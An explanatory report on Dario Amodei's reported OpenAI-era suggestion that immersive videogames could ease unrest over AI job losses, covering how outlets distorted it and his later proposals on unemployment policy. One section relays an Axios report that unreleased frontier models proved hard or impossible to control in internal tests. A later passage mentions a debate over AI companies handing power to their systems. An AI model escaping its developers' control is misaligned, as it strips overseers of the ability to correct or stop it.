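# Dario Amodei's suggestion that immersive videogames could ease political strife over AI job losses

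## What the Wall Street Journal reported

In November 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had once suggested that immersive videogames might ease political strife if AI put many people out of work. Amodei made the suggestion in workplace chat messages at OpenAI, which he left in 2020 before co-founding Anthropic.

### The Amodeis, OpenAI and Anthropic

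OpenAI and Anthropic build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. The companies are now rivals, but Anthropic's founders used to work at OpenAI. According to The Week's *Anthropic’s multibillionaire founders* (2026), seven former OpenAI employees lead Anthropic. Dario, 43, is chief executive. Daniela, 39, is president, chairs the board and runs the business day to day.

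The fullest retelling of the Journal's findings about the siblings' lives is a Chinese article, *从拒绝马斯克到掌管Anthropic，这对兄妹的故事比AI更离奇* (2026), from the news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix, or ifeng). The siblings grew up in San Francisco's Mission District. Their father, Riccardo, was a leather designer from Tuscany, and their mother, Elena Engel, worked on building and renovating public libraries. Dario taught Daniela to play videogames when she was small. He studied at Caltech, then Stanford, and did a doctorate at Princeton, shifting from physics towards biology. In 2003, while still at Caltech, he joined the protests against the Iraq war and read the Pasadena city council a student petition about the military use of technology. His father died of hepatitis C in 2006, a few years before doctors could cure most cases, and Dario has since connected that death with his hope that AI will speed up medicine.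 Elon Musk offered him a job in 2010, but he turned it down because he thought his skills suited computational biology better than rocket engineering.

Daniela went to the University of California, Santa Cruz, on a classical flute scholarship, earned a degree in literature and worked in international development before joining the payments company Stripe in 2013. Stripe's chief technology officer at the time was Greg Brockman. He sometimes visited the house near Glen Park in San Francisco that Daniela and Dario shared with Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later married Daniela. Brockman helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and tried to recruit Dario, who did not agree to join until 2016. Daniela followed in about 2018.

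Over the next two years the siblings fell out with Brockman over management authority and AI safety. A group of like-minded employees formed around Dario and called themselves "the Pandas", after his favourite animal. He and some of them left in 2020 and set up Anthropic in 2021. A shorter Ukrainian summary of the Journal's article, InternetUA's *Anthropic змінює правила гри в індустрії ШІ завдяки незвичайному керівництву* (2026), dates the departure to 2021, probably because it confuses it with Anthropic's founding. These dates are the only evidence for when Amodei made the remark. They place it between 2016 and 2020, so he was speculating about mass joblessness well before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

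### The profile

Berber Jin, Maxwell Zeff and Keach Hagey wrote the profile, which the Journal published on Friday, November 20, 2026, under the headline *They Run Anthropic. They Want to Keep It Weird. They're Brother and Sister.* Most of the retellings followed on Monday, November 23.

The "weird" in the headline comes from Anthropic's unofficial motto, "Keep Anthropic weird". Daniela gave employees that message about two years earlier, when the company was growing quickly, at a staff gathering in a 16-acre garden near the Santa Cruz Mountains. Bookcases about three metres tall stood on the lawn, and employees played games and wove friendship bracelets.

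Much of the profile, as 凤凰网 retells it, consists of similar anecdotes. Karnofsky once turned a recipe of Dario's into the Power Smoothie, a blueberry and kale drink meant to be nutritious and convenient while causing as little animal suffering as possible. More than half of Anthropic's founders lived in the Glen Park house at some point. Dario appeared at a developer conference with a loaf of bread on his head. He shares his views on AI and politics with the whole staff at meetings called "Dario Vision Quests", and only his chief of staff reports to him directly.

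Anthropic interviews applicants about their values, to find people who believe in its safety mission and are not there only for the pay. It told investors that in the year to September 2026 it lost 1% of its staff to departures it regretted. Fortune reported that Dario told the Dwarkesh Podcast he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture.

The videogame remark is one of a series of anecdotes, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Jin, Zeff and Hagey were profiling an unusual company and the two people who run it, and nothing in the retellings suggests that they set out to establish what Amodei thought about unemployment, then or now. InternetUA could summarise the profile without mentioning games.

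### The stock market debut

The profile appeared one day after Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the company raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering, including SpaceX's, which raised $75 billion in June. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows that day on worries about AI, and that protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco.

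Articles about the remark value Anthropic at anywhere from a little over $1 trillion to more than $2 trillion, mostly because they use values from different times. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) gives the value at the offer price, which it took from Axios, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) gives the exact closing price on the first day of trading.

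| Moment | Share price | Value of the company | Outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, last private funding round | not yet trading | $965 billion | Inquisitr |
| November 18, offer price set | $83 | about $1.5 trillion | Inquisitr |
| November 19, early trading | $111.50 at the open, $114.99 at the peak | more than $2 trillion | CBS News |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | no figure given | EconoTimes |
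| November 20, close | back near the offer price | about $1.18 trillion | 凤凰网 |

The last figure is a fifth lower than the second, though the share price was about the same on both days, probably because the two figures count different numbers of shares. Axios's estimate was "fully diluted", which means that it included shares that people have a right to receive but do not yet hold. Dividing value by price gives roughly 18 billion shares for Axios and 14 billion for the later figure, which would make sense if the later one covered only existing shares. The apparent two-fifths drop in Anthropic's value, from $2 trillion to $1.18 trillion, therefore mixes two ways of counting. The share price fell by about a quarter from the first trade on Thursday to the close on Friday.

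Even after that fall, each of the siblings held stock worth more than $21 billion. Both have promised to give 80% of their founding shares to charity, or about $17 billion apiece at that price. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei Once Suggested Immersive Video Games Could Calm AI Job-Loss Unrest*, points out that under the company's prospectus, the founders can revoke these pledges, which are not legally binding.

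### The evidence for the remark

The Journal's evidence is a set of messages on Slack, a chat program that companies use for internal discussion. Other outlets quote very little of the Journal's wording about these messages. Faisal quotes its description of the problem, "political strife caused by AI-induced joblessness", and Wilkins (2026), in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used*, quotes its name for the remedy, "immersive video games". The term "hyper-addictive" appears in Wilkins's headline but in none of the phrases that outlets quote from the Journal. The outlets paraphrase the rest, and none reproduces a message in Amodei's own words.

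The paraphrases disagree about when the messages circulated widely: 凤凰网 says at the time, and Faisal says later. If colleagues were sharing them around OpenAI in, say, 2018, then staff already discussed the idea, and many former employees could confirm or correct the Journal's account. Messages that spread only years afterwards would be a different kind of evidence, because somebody would have picked them out with hindsight, possibly once Amodei was running a competitor. A loose phrase such as "widely circulated" would allow both readings, so the disagreement may only reflect two writers filling in a date that the Journal left open.

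The reports also differ on what he was doing in the messages. Jornal 24 Horas' *CEO da Anthropic teria sugerido usar games para acalmar ‘desempregados pela IA’* (2026), a Brazilian reprint of an article from the technology site TecMundo, says Amodei and his colleagues discussed what to do if AI made many people unemployed, and that he suggested games as one solution. Wilkins writes that he "defended his idea in rigorous debates". 凤凰网 gives both versions. It first says that Amodei proposed a bold idea, and later that he argued with colleagues over whether immersive games might be one way to ease the conflict.

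These accounts are compatible, since people put ideas forward in arguments and then defend them, and Faisal's wording, in which Amodei raised the idea in debates with colleagues, covers both. But they leave very different impressions. Someone who proposes a remedy presumably thinks it would work, whereas someone arguing on a company chat channel may be trying out a position. In Wilkins's version, the strongest, Amodei holds that games "would serve as the political solution" to unrest. Faisal and 凤凰网 both include a "might", and 凤凰网 presents games as only one possible way among others. The tentative version is safer to rely on, since a writer retelling a good story is more likely to drop a "might" than to add one.

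These outlets all depend on the same article, so their agreement is not further evidence that the messages exist. Some used the article only indirectly. For example, *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses* (Thakker, 2026) relied on a summary on the news aggregator Techmeme and a short item by the news site NewsBytes, because the Journal's article was behind a paywall. The claim therefore depends on the Journal's reporting. In its favour, three named reporters at a major newspaper cited written messages, which are better evidence than a former colleague's memory of a conversation. Anthropic had made no public comment by November 23, according to Faisal, but this is weak support at best because companies ignore awkward stories whether or not they are true.

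### What nobody has reported

No outlet gives a date for the messages or says how many there were. Without the full exchange, readers can't tell what Amodei was replying to, what his colleagues said back, or whether games were his main answer or one of several that included money. The last point matters for judging him, because suggesting games instead of an income is much harsher than suggesting them in addition to one.

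The description of the games is just as vague. "Immersive" could describe a virtual-reality headset, an online role-playing world with thousands of players, or a simulation that AI might one day build. Both Faisal and Jornal 24 Horas observe that the Journal did not explain how any of these would reduce conflict. The Brazilian article repeats a guess from the games site IGN that the plan was to keep the unemployed entertained so that they would complain less. This is a natural guess, and most critics have reacted to it, but the Journal did not report it. Amodei could equally have been thinking that games, like jobs, give people company, or goals and a sense of getting better at something. "Political strife" is also undefined and could mean anything from angry elections to riots.

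It is also unclear how serious Amodei was. If Wilkins is right about the rigorous debates, Amodei cared enough about the idea to argue for it at some length. But in the late 2010s, people in the small research company's chat speculated freely about a future that most of the world was not yet thinking about, and people at the Glen Park house had made stranger proposals.

No source presents Amodei's remark as a plan of OpenAI or of Anthropic, which did not yet exist when he spoke. 凤凰网 found no evidence that OpenAI ever made it a project. Faisal notes that the Journal did not call it an official proposal, and according to Thakker, NewsBytes described it as a suggestion, not an official plan.

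Nobody has established whether Amodei still believes this. Wilkins calls his present view uncertain, and Thakker found no response from him. The remedies he has since proposed in public are financial, such as a tax-funded basic income.

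## How the remark spread and what critics said

The remark began to receive its own coverage on Sunday, November 22, two days after the Journal published the profile. By Tuesday, writers had retold it in English, Russian, German, Portuguese and Chinese, and several had changed it.

### From the profile to a viral post

On the Sunday, Techmeme listed the profile with a summary that mentioned the games. At 12:51 p.m. New York time the same day, Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, put a one-sentence version on its X account, which it also uses to post news. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CEO on AI job losses* (2026) reproduces the post. After "JUST IN", Polymarket wrote that Amodei had "reportedly suggested immersive video games could pacify the masses left jobless by AI" and so prevent widespread political unrest, and it credited the Journal.

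The post had 221 likes, 41 replies and 35 reposts when 24/7 Wall St. copied it that Sunday. On Monday, Faisal reported in Paktechstan, a small technology site, that it had reached about 1.5 million views and more than 13,000 likes. No other source confirms these later figures, so they are best treated as rough, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on somebody's screen. Still, Polymarket's sentence was probably the only version of the story many people saw, because the profile was behind a paywall.

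24/7 Wall St., a financial news site, wrote up Polymarket's post for investors and listed it as the only source. The site said Amodei had "reportedly told the Wall Street Journal" about using games to placate displaced workers and was "openly discussing" the subject. The Journal's evidence was old messages between colleagues, not an interview. The site's main mistake probably came from relying on the post, which ended with a dash and "WSJ" to credit the newspaper. A hurried writer could easily think this meant Amodei had spoken to the Journal.

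24/7 Wall St. then argued that if the head of an AI company is already planning for mass joblessness, the industry must privately expect it sooner than its public statements suggest. But Amodei wrote the messages in 2020 at the latest, at a different company, so they aren't evidence of what Anthropic expects now. The argument would have some force if he had written them in November 2026. The site also took the post's likes as a sign of "genuine debate", but 221 likes are weak evidence of that.

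The wider coverage began on Monday. The Russian news site Life.ru published *Работы нет, но вы играйте* (2026) at 12:52 p.m. in Moscow, before 5 a.m. in New York. Wilkins published his article for the American technology site Futurism the same day, as did Faisal and Thakker. Gerke covered the remark in *Gaming gegen soziale Unruhen* for the German computer hardware site Hardwareluxx. IGN and the Brazilian site TecMundo also covered it. In China, 凤凰网 included the remark in its long account of the siblings' lives. Faisal also mentions articles by India Today and NewsBytes.

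Faisal thinks the timing helped the remark spread, and that seems right. Anthropic had made its record stock market debut only days earlier, and share prices were falling. 24/7 Wall St. ran its item next to posts about President Trump's warning that the stock market "crash" would get worse and South Korea's preparations to use its market stabilisation fund for the first time since 2008. Videogames were also in the news. *Grand Theft Auto VI* had come out that week and, according to another post on the same page, took $3.79 billion on its first day, more than four times what its predecessor took in 2013.

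Many people were already worried about their jobs. Jornal 24 Horas cites a Pew Research Center survey released in September. In 34 of the 37 countries surveyed, people tended to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Brazil, 42% expected fewer jobs and 13% expected more. The share of Americans who feared losing their own job to AI had risen by seven percentage points in two years.

### How the retellings differ

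In the most cautious retellings of the Journal's account, immersive games "might" ease political strife. The table compares this wording with that of six other versions. The Russian, German and Portuguese phrases are translated.

| Version | How it describes the remark | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Polymarket's post | Games "could pacify the masses" and prevent unrest | Omits that the remark was years old; aims the games at people instead of at a conflict |
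| 24/7 Wall St., article | Amodei "told" the Journal and is "openly discussing" it | Turns private messages into a current public statement |
| Wilkins, headline | "Hyper-addictive" games could "stave off revolution" | Adds addiction; enlarges strife into revolution |
| Life.ru, page title | Amodei "called for" immersing millions of jobless people in games | Turns a suggestion into an appeal; adds a number |
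| Gerke, headline | Amodei "saw" games as an "answer" to AI unemployment | Keeps the past tense; drops the "might" |
| Jornal 24 Horas, headline | Amodei "reportedly suggested" using games to calm the unemployed | Keeps the doubt about the report; aims the games at people |

The change of date matters most for judging Amodei. Polymarket used the past tense, but it gave no year, used his present job title and opened with "JUST IN", so readers had good reason to think he had said it that week. Wilkins makes this mistake in the 24/7 Wall St. article, which begins in the present tense, with a chief executive who "has a telling idea", and only later makes clear that Amodei "once" held the view and may not hold it now. If the head of a company worth more than a trillion dollars called for such a thing in 2026, he would be saying what should happen to people whose work his own products do, but in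 the late 2010s Amodei was a researcher arguing with colleagues about products that did not yet exist.

The retellings also changed the target of the games, though less obviously. The Journal wrote of easing strife, which has more than one side and can be reduced in many ways, some of which would leave the unemployed better off. Polymarket replaced "strife" with "the masses", 24/7 Wall St. with "workers", and the Brazilian headline with "the unemployed". In each version, the people themselves are the problem, and somebody above them is deciding how to keep them quiet. That is a possible reading of what Amodei wrote, but a reader who starts from "pacify the masses" will not notice that the Journal never gave his reasoning.

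"Hyper-addictive" also goes well beyond "immersive". A designer can want a game to absorb its players without wanting to harm them by making it hard to stop. Wilkins uses the milder "immersive" in the article below the headline. Life.ru's Russian page title also strengthened the wording, by turning the adjective into a verb. The Journal had written about immersive games, and the title said Amodei wanted to immerse millions of people in them.

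Life.ru's article is much more accurate than its title. It correctly places the discussion on OpenAI's Slack and describes games as one of the ways Amodei considered to reduce tension. Its main headline, roughly "There's no work, but you keep playing", is a joke based on a remark that Russian readers would recognise. In 2016 Dmitry Medvedev, then prime minister, told pensioners in Crimea that there was no money but that they should hang in there, and the line came to stand for officials who offer encouragement instead of help. The article ends with an earlier proposal by Kaplan Panesh, a member of the Russian parliament, to bar companies from replacing more than 10% of their staff with AI each year and require them to retrain the people whose jobs they automate.

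Gerke's headline and summary also differ, though less sharply. The headline calls games an "answer" to unemployment, while the summary calls them a "possible means" against social unrest, which is close to the Journal's meaning. Most of the distortion is therefore in headlines and a single social media post, but those are the parts that people share. The exception is 24/7 Wall St., whose article is as wrong as its headline. It is also the only version whose writer lists no source except the Polymarket post.

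### Objections to the idea

Jornal 24 Horas reported that most posts about the remark on X, Reddit and other platforms were critical, but it gave no count and named none of the posters. Many asked how people without wages were supposed to buy games. Others replied that the idea could work only if somebody paid people to play.

These critics argue that people without wages have to cover rent and food before the price of a game matters. The objection is hard to answer if Amodei meant games to replace an income, but much weaker if he meant people to have both. Paying people to play would in effect give them an income too, though on an odd condition. Nobody has reported which he meant, so the critics may be attacking a position he never held.

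Wilkins fears that games would keep the unemployed content, whereas the people on social media thought they would fail to. He calls the idea dystopian and argues that part of it may already be happening without anyone having planned it, though he thinks mass automation is still a long way off.

His example is *Grand Theft Auto VI*. He cites surveys suggesting that up to 12.5 million people in the United States may have rearranged their work and social lives around its release. He argues that if all of them had instead protested for a concrete demand, such as reversing the Trump administration's policy of exposing retirement savings to companies like Anthropic, they would have formed one of the largest protest movements ever. He compares this to the biggest day of protest against the invasion of Iraq, when roughly 10 to 15 million people turned out in 600 cities around the world.

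These figures show that a single game can occupy as many people as an enormous protest, but not that the game kept anybody from protesting. Many of the 12.5 million would have to have been ready to march and stayed home to play instead, and Wilkins offers no evidence that they did. Many of them evidently had jobs to work around, so they were not the people the remark was about. The number is also an upper estimate of what people may have done, and it covers a few unusual days.

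Another of Wilkins's own examples counts against his argument. He says that anger at big technology companies played a key role in the midterm elections earlier that month. Americans had been playing videogames in huge numbers for years by then, and many were still angry enough to vote on it. He could fairly reply that voting isn't the kind of mass movement he means, and that nothing so far has threatened the position of large corporations. But games are only one of many possible reasons such a movement hasn't formed.

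His argument is stronger as a claim about who would lose if games did ease political strife. People who stop protesting also stop pressing governments and companies to deal with the cause of the protest. The core of the philosophical case against pacification is that calming the public does harm for this reason.

Wilkins, Faisal and Jornal 24 Horas quote no one who defends the idea. Writers such as Faisal and Thakker come closest when they insist that it was an old remark and not a plan, but they are defending the story's accuracy and don't argue that games would help.

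Some people who follow AI closely seem to have found the remark less important than social media did. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, returned from a vacation with the November 26 issue, *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Its introduction lists the largest events he had missed, including the stock market fall, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude, and a dispute over whether AI companies will end up handing power to their systems. The videogame remark is not among them. The table of contents does list an item on "Dario and the vision quests", a reference to the staff meetings that the profile described.

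### The Axios report of November 24

While the remark was still circulating, a more serious story about Anthropic appeared. On Tuesday, November 24, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be safely released. She relied on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said both companies have models far more powerful than anything they sell to the public, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests.

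Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others thought the companies should stop training new models. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers and employees said they feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, which could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of the models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

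Mills's report and the Journal's anecdote about the videogame remark had only their subject and week of publication in common. Mills wrote about whether people can control the newest models, while the anecdote was about what people might do all day if AI took their jobs. Mills cited many unnamed current insiders describing a present disagreement. The Journal had written messages, at least six years old, from one identified man.

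The two subjects could still affect each other. If the companies held back their strongest models, employers might replace fewer people with AI, or replace them more slowly, and Mills writes that the problem could significantly slow the AI boom. But some people who want to keep the models inside the companies would still let customers use them through products for business, science and mathematics. The public might then never be able to use the most powerful systems directly, but could still lose jobs to them.

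### Amodei's public replies

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic is known to have replied to the coverage of the remark, though on November 25, the day after the Axios report, Amodei posted a long reply on X to a different accusation.

According to Mowshowitz, critics had been asking how humans would avoid handing power to AI systems once those systems became much more capable than people. Many had accused Anthropic of planning to hand it over, a position he calls "Handoverism". He himself thinks Anthropic has no plan on the question. Amodei answered the latest of these accusations at length.

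The contrast suggests that he thought only the accusation about power was worth answering. That accusation concerns what Anthropic intends to do now, so its chief executive could answer by stating the company's position. The videogame remark was something he had once argued in a chat. Confirming it would keep the story in the news for another week, and if he disputed it, anyone who had kept the messages could publish them. He would have these reasons to stay silent whether or not he still believed in the idea, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thinks now.

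By December 3, Amodei had published another policy essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #197*, he set out five things that AI legislation should include and described steps that Anthropic had taken on its own.

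## What Amodei has said about jobs since

Amodei has written at length about work and unemployment since he left OpenAI. Unlike the chat messages, these statements have dates and a context. They show his later views on how people might live without jobs and how governments might prevent the political trouble he expects, though they can't settle what he meant at OpenAI.

### Videogames in *Machines of Loving Grace*

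The closest public parallel to the remark is in Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on how well the world could go with powerful AI. Near the end, he addresses worries about how people would find meaning and survive economically if AI did everything.

Amodei doubts that a task becomes meaningless once an AI can do it better, partly because of his own experience. He spends "plenty of time playing video games", swimming, walking and talking to friends, none of which has any economic value. He might spend a day trying to get better at a game without minding that somebody else is far better at it. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people who also want accomplishment or competition could spend years on a difficult project, much as people now start companies or try to become actors.

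In this passage of the essay, games are one of several things people enjoy without being paid. The passage doesn't connect them with unrest, whereas in the Journal's account their purpose is to ease political strife. It fits the kinder reading of the remark, in which games give people without jobs something absorbing to do. But Amodei wrote the essay for the public, at least four years after the messages, so it is weak evidence of what he was thinking at the time of the messages. His example also comes from a comfortable life, since a chief executive who spends a day on a game still has a salary and a job to go back to.

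Amodei called the economic question harder than the one about meaning, and he didn't expect games to replace lost income. In the short term he expected people to stay employed, because if AI does 90% of a job, workers can concentrate on the other 10%, produce much more and earn more. In the long run he thought AI would become so capable and cheap that this would stop working. Society would then need a new arrangement, and he suspected that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no work requirement, would "only be a small part of a solution". One of his stranger suggestions was an economy run by AI systems that hand out resources to people. He gave no date for the job losses and no unemployment rate.

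### How the forecast changed

In a May 2025 interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. He told AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the problem. He thought it quite possible that cancer would be cured and the economy would grow by 10% a year while "20% of people don't have jobs". Later articles often call this his "bloodbath" forecast, but that word comes from the Axios headline and isn't in any of the remarks Axios quoted.

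Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He kept the figure of half of entry-level jobs and the timeframe of one to five years, but this time gave no unemployment rate. He also corrected readers who thought he had said AI was already taking jobs, and agreed that it probably wasn't. At one point he described the jobs as "disrupted", which is looser than Axios's "wipe out" because a disrupted job may still exist. He wrote that workers had recovered from earlier technologies, but that he would "bet pretty strongly against" the same happening with AI.

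Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, quotes Amodei as saying in May that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do". Amodei had made the same argument in 2024, and again in January, when he presented it as a stage that comes before machines do nearly everything. Lichtenberg treats the May remark as a more moderate position, followed by a return to alarm in June. Someone who heard only that remark could easily think Amodei was predicting the final outcome rather than describing the near future.

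The June statement was Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), an essay on how governments should respond to AI. He wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant and enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". In the essay, he did not estimate what percentage of jobs could be lost or by when.

Amodei has qualified the forecast without withdrawing it. He has become less exact about how many jobs will be lost and when, and more worried that they won't come back. In 2025 he mainly warned of a spike in unemployment. By June 2026 he was asking what to do if demand for human work fell permanently.

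Counted from the Axios interview, "one to five years" runs from May 2026 to May 2030, so the early end has already passed without the predicted spike. Amodei used the same range in January without saying when it began, and if the count restarts each time he repeats it, the forecast can never fail. *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026), published on November 25, still gives the five-year limit, but its summary refers to "some" entry-level jobs, not half.

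In his most recent comments, reported in EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* on December 7, Amodei said that risks to employment could affect how fast companies deploy AI in the United States, but he opposed a unilateral pause by the American industry.

### Why he expects AI to be different

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recounts the history of farming, which many economists would cite against him. Ploughs and threshing machines first made farmers more productive, which raised their wages. Later machines did almost all the work, and farm employment collapsed. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and only a few per cent do now. Workers moved to factories and then to offices, because the economy has no fixed amount of work. Economists call the belief in a fixed amount the "lump of labour" fallacy, and some accused Amodei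 of it.

He has four reasons for thinking the pattern will break. AI is improving faster than people can retrain. It covers most mental work at once, so a junior lawyer who loses a job can't simply move into finance or consulting, and AI may also be good at whatever new jobs appear. It seems to be moving from weak to strong performance in many fields, which could leave people of lower intellectual ability as an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". Developers also quickly fix its weaknesses. When an ordinary machine does 99% of a task, people can make a living from the last 1%, but an AI company can collect examples of that 1% and train the next model on them.

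Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagrees with Amodei most clearly on the last reason. In July 2026, as Lichtenberg reports, McCrory wrote that he saw no significant effect of AI on the US labour market and didn't expect one to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He argued that AI's abilities are uneven and that the Labor Department lists no occupation in which people use Claude for every task. Lichtenberg's headline goes too far in saying this shows that Amodei was wrong, since Amodei had agreed in January that AI probably wasn't displacing workers yet. They disagree about whether the gaps in AI's abilities will last. McCrory's data describe the gaps in current models, and Amodei predicts that later models will close them.

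Amodei also considers comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because time spent typing is time away from surgery. By the same logic, people could keep the work where AI's advantage over them is smallest. Amodei replies that if AI is thousands of times more productive, dealing with a person may be more trouble than the person's work is worth, and that wages could be tiny even if some work remained. This reply is reasonable, because comparative advantage guarantees that both sides can gain from trade, but not that people can earn enough from it to live on.

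Anthropic's economists have since modelled several scenarios for 2030. In the milder ones, unemployment stays within its historical range, according to Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) describes the most extreme scenario, in which AI outperforms people at nearly all knowledge work, the economy grows by 15% a year, and unemployment rises well above the level of a typical recession.

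The Chinese financial outlet Yicai gives more of the numbers in *程序员转行电工？* (2026). In the extreme scenario, knowledge workers fall from 62.2% of the workforce to 48.7%. Some move into jobs such as nursing or electrical work, but 8.3% of the workforce is left without work. Added to unemployment of about 4%, that would bring the total rate to roughly 12%, towards the lower end of Amodei's 2025 range. The model leaves out robots, which could make the outcome worse, and any government response, which could make it better.

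### The remedies

In the Axios interview Amodei suggested a "token tax", named after the small pieces of text that language models process. The government would take perhaps 3% of the money a company earned each time its model was used, and redistribute it. *Token Taxes* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a similar charge that sellers would add at the point of sale, based on a customer's use of the model. Amodei's version would fall on the company's revenue, though the company could try to recover it through higher prices.

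In January he added measures for private companies and wealthy people. He said companies could use AI to do more with the same staff instead of cutting jobs, and might eventually keep paying employees who no longer produced anything of economic value. He also said rich people should give more away, as Anthropic's founders have promised to do. He thought a problem of this size would still need progressive taxation, and argued that billionaires should support a good tax because they would otherwise get "a bad version designed by a mob". He warned that job losses could bring public anger and perhaps civil unrest, which is close to the strife in the Journal's account, but he now proposed a tax as the response.

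The most detailed plan is Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026), which the company released alongside the June essay. It sorts policies by the unemployment rate at which governments should use them. The table lists the main policies.

| Policy | Who pays | Who receives | When it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better data on AI and jobs | Government, with AI companies reporting on use | Nobody directly | Now |
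| Universal capital accounts | Government, possibly with shares in AI companies | Children, then young adults and exposed workers, then all working-age adults | Unemployment near 5%, with many people changing jobs |
| Wage insurance | Government | People who lose a job and take a worse-paid one | Near 5% |
| Retention tax credits | Government, through lower tax receipts | Companies that keep staff and move them into new roles | Near 5% |
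| Longer unemployment insurance | Government and employers | People who have lost jobs | Near 10% |
| Payments for basic needs | Government | People whose insurance has run out, and new workers who can't find a first job | Near 10% |
| UBI | Possibly AI companies, investors or consumers, through taxes | Everyone | Above historical peaks |

Anthropic puts measurement first because the other policies depend on it. It wants governments to fund faster surveys, require reports from AI companies and set up a small unit to watch for early signs of trouble. It also wants them to replace the old computer systems that delayed unemployment payments during the pandemic.

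Wage insurance is meant to get people back to work quickly. Somebody who earned $60,000 and can now find only a $45,000 job might refuse it and keep looking. If the government paid the $15,000 difference for a limited time, that person could accept the job more easily. Anthropic cites American evidence that wage insurance can pay for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher income tax, but admits that the results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It also acknowledges that retention credits can prop up unproductive companies and invite fraud.

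A universal capital account is an investment account for every person, so that everyone owns a share of economic growth. The US government has begun to open accounts for newborn children, and Anthropic would extend them to adults, who could withdraw money to retrain or move. The accounts grow slowly. At a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $1,400 in five years and $7,600 in thirty. Anthropic concedes that they would do little for anyone who loses a job soon, but wants to start them early for that reason.

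At around 10% unemployment, Anthropic would also support rules on how quickly companies displace workers. The rules would have to cover every company in the field, because one that slowed down alone would lose business to its competitors. This fits Amodei's recent comments, in which he accepted that employment risks might slow deployment but rejected a pause by one country's industry.

UBI is only a possibility for the worst case. In his essay, Amodei supports long-term income payments if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, and suggests funding them with taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax, the tax on profits from selling assets. Anthropic is more cautious, writing that it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. An earlier list of its policy ideas came with a similar disclaimer. Anthropic is more definite about the cheaper measures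 than about UBI, which would replace lost wages for everybody.

The trigger for UBI is also very high. US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020 and about 25% in the Great Depression. Depending on which peak counts, unemployment across much or all of the 10–20% range Amodei forecast in 2025 would lead to longer unemployment insurance rather than a basic income. The roughly 12% unemployment in the extreme scenario probably would too.

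### What a basic income would cost

Amodei's essay gives no amount for a basic income. A useful reference point is the $1,000 a month for every adult that Andrew Yang proposed when he ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination.

The Census Bureau estimated that the United States had about 267 million adults in 2024. At $12,000 each, the payments would cost $3.2 trillion a year. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Budget Office, so the programme would use roughly three-fifths of federal revenue. The $12,000 would still be less than the official poverty guideline for a person living alone, which was $15,650 in 2025.

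The net cost would be lower, because many people would pay part or all of the money back in higher taxes and the payments could replace some existing benefits. But the government would still have to raise the full amount before paying it out.

The token tax would raise far less than the $3.2 trillion. In January Amodei imagined AI companies, chipmakers and perhaps the businesses that build on them earning about $3 trillion a year in total. A 3% tax on that would raise $90 billion, or about $28 a month for each American adult. Even taking all $3 trillion would not be enough. Axios wrote that the token tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advanced as fast as Amodei expected. Raising $1 trillion a year at 3% would require revenue of about $33 trillion, more than the US economy now produces.

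A broader tax on capital is more promising, but only if AI makes the economy grow very quickly. Yicai reports that in Anthropic's extreme scenario, US output reaches $44.4 trillion in 2030, about a third more than it would without AI. The share going to owners of capital rises from about 40% to 54.8%. By these figures, owners would receive roughly $11 trillion a year more than without AI, while total wages would hardly change. A tax of about 30% on that gain would cover the $3.2 trillion.

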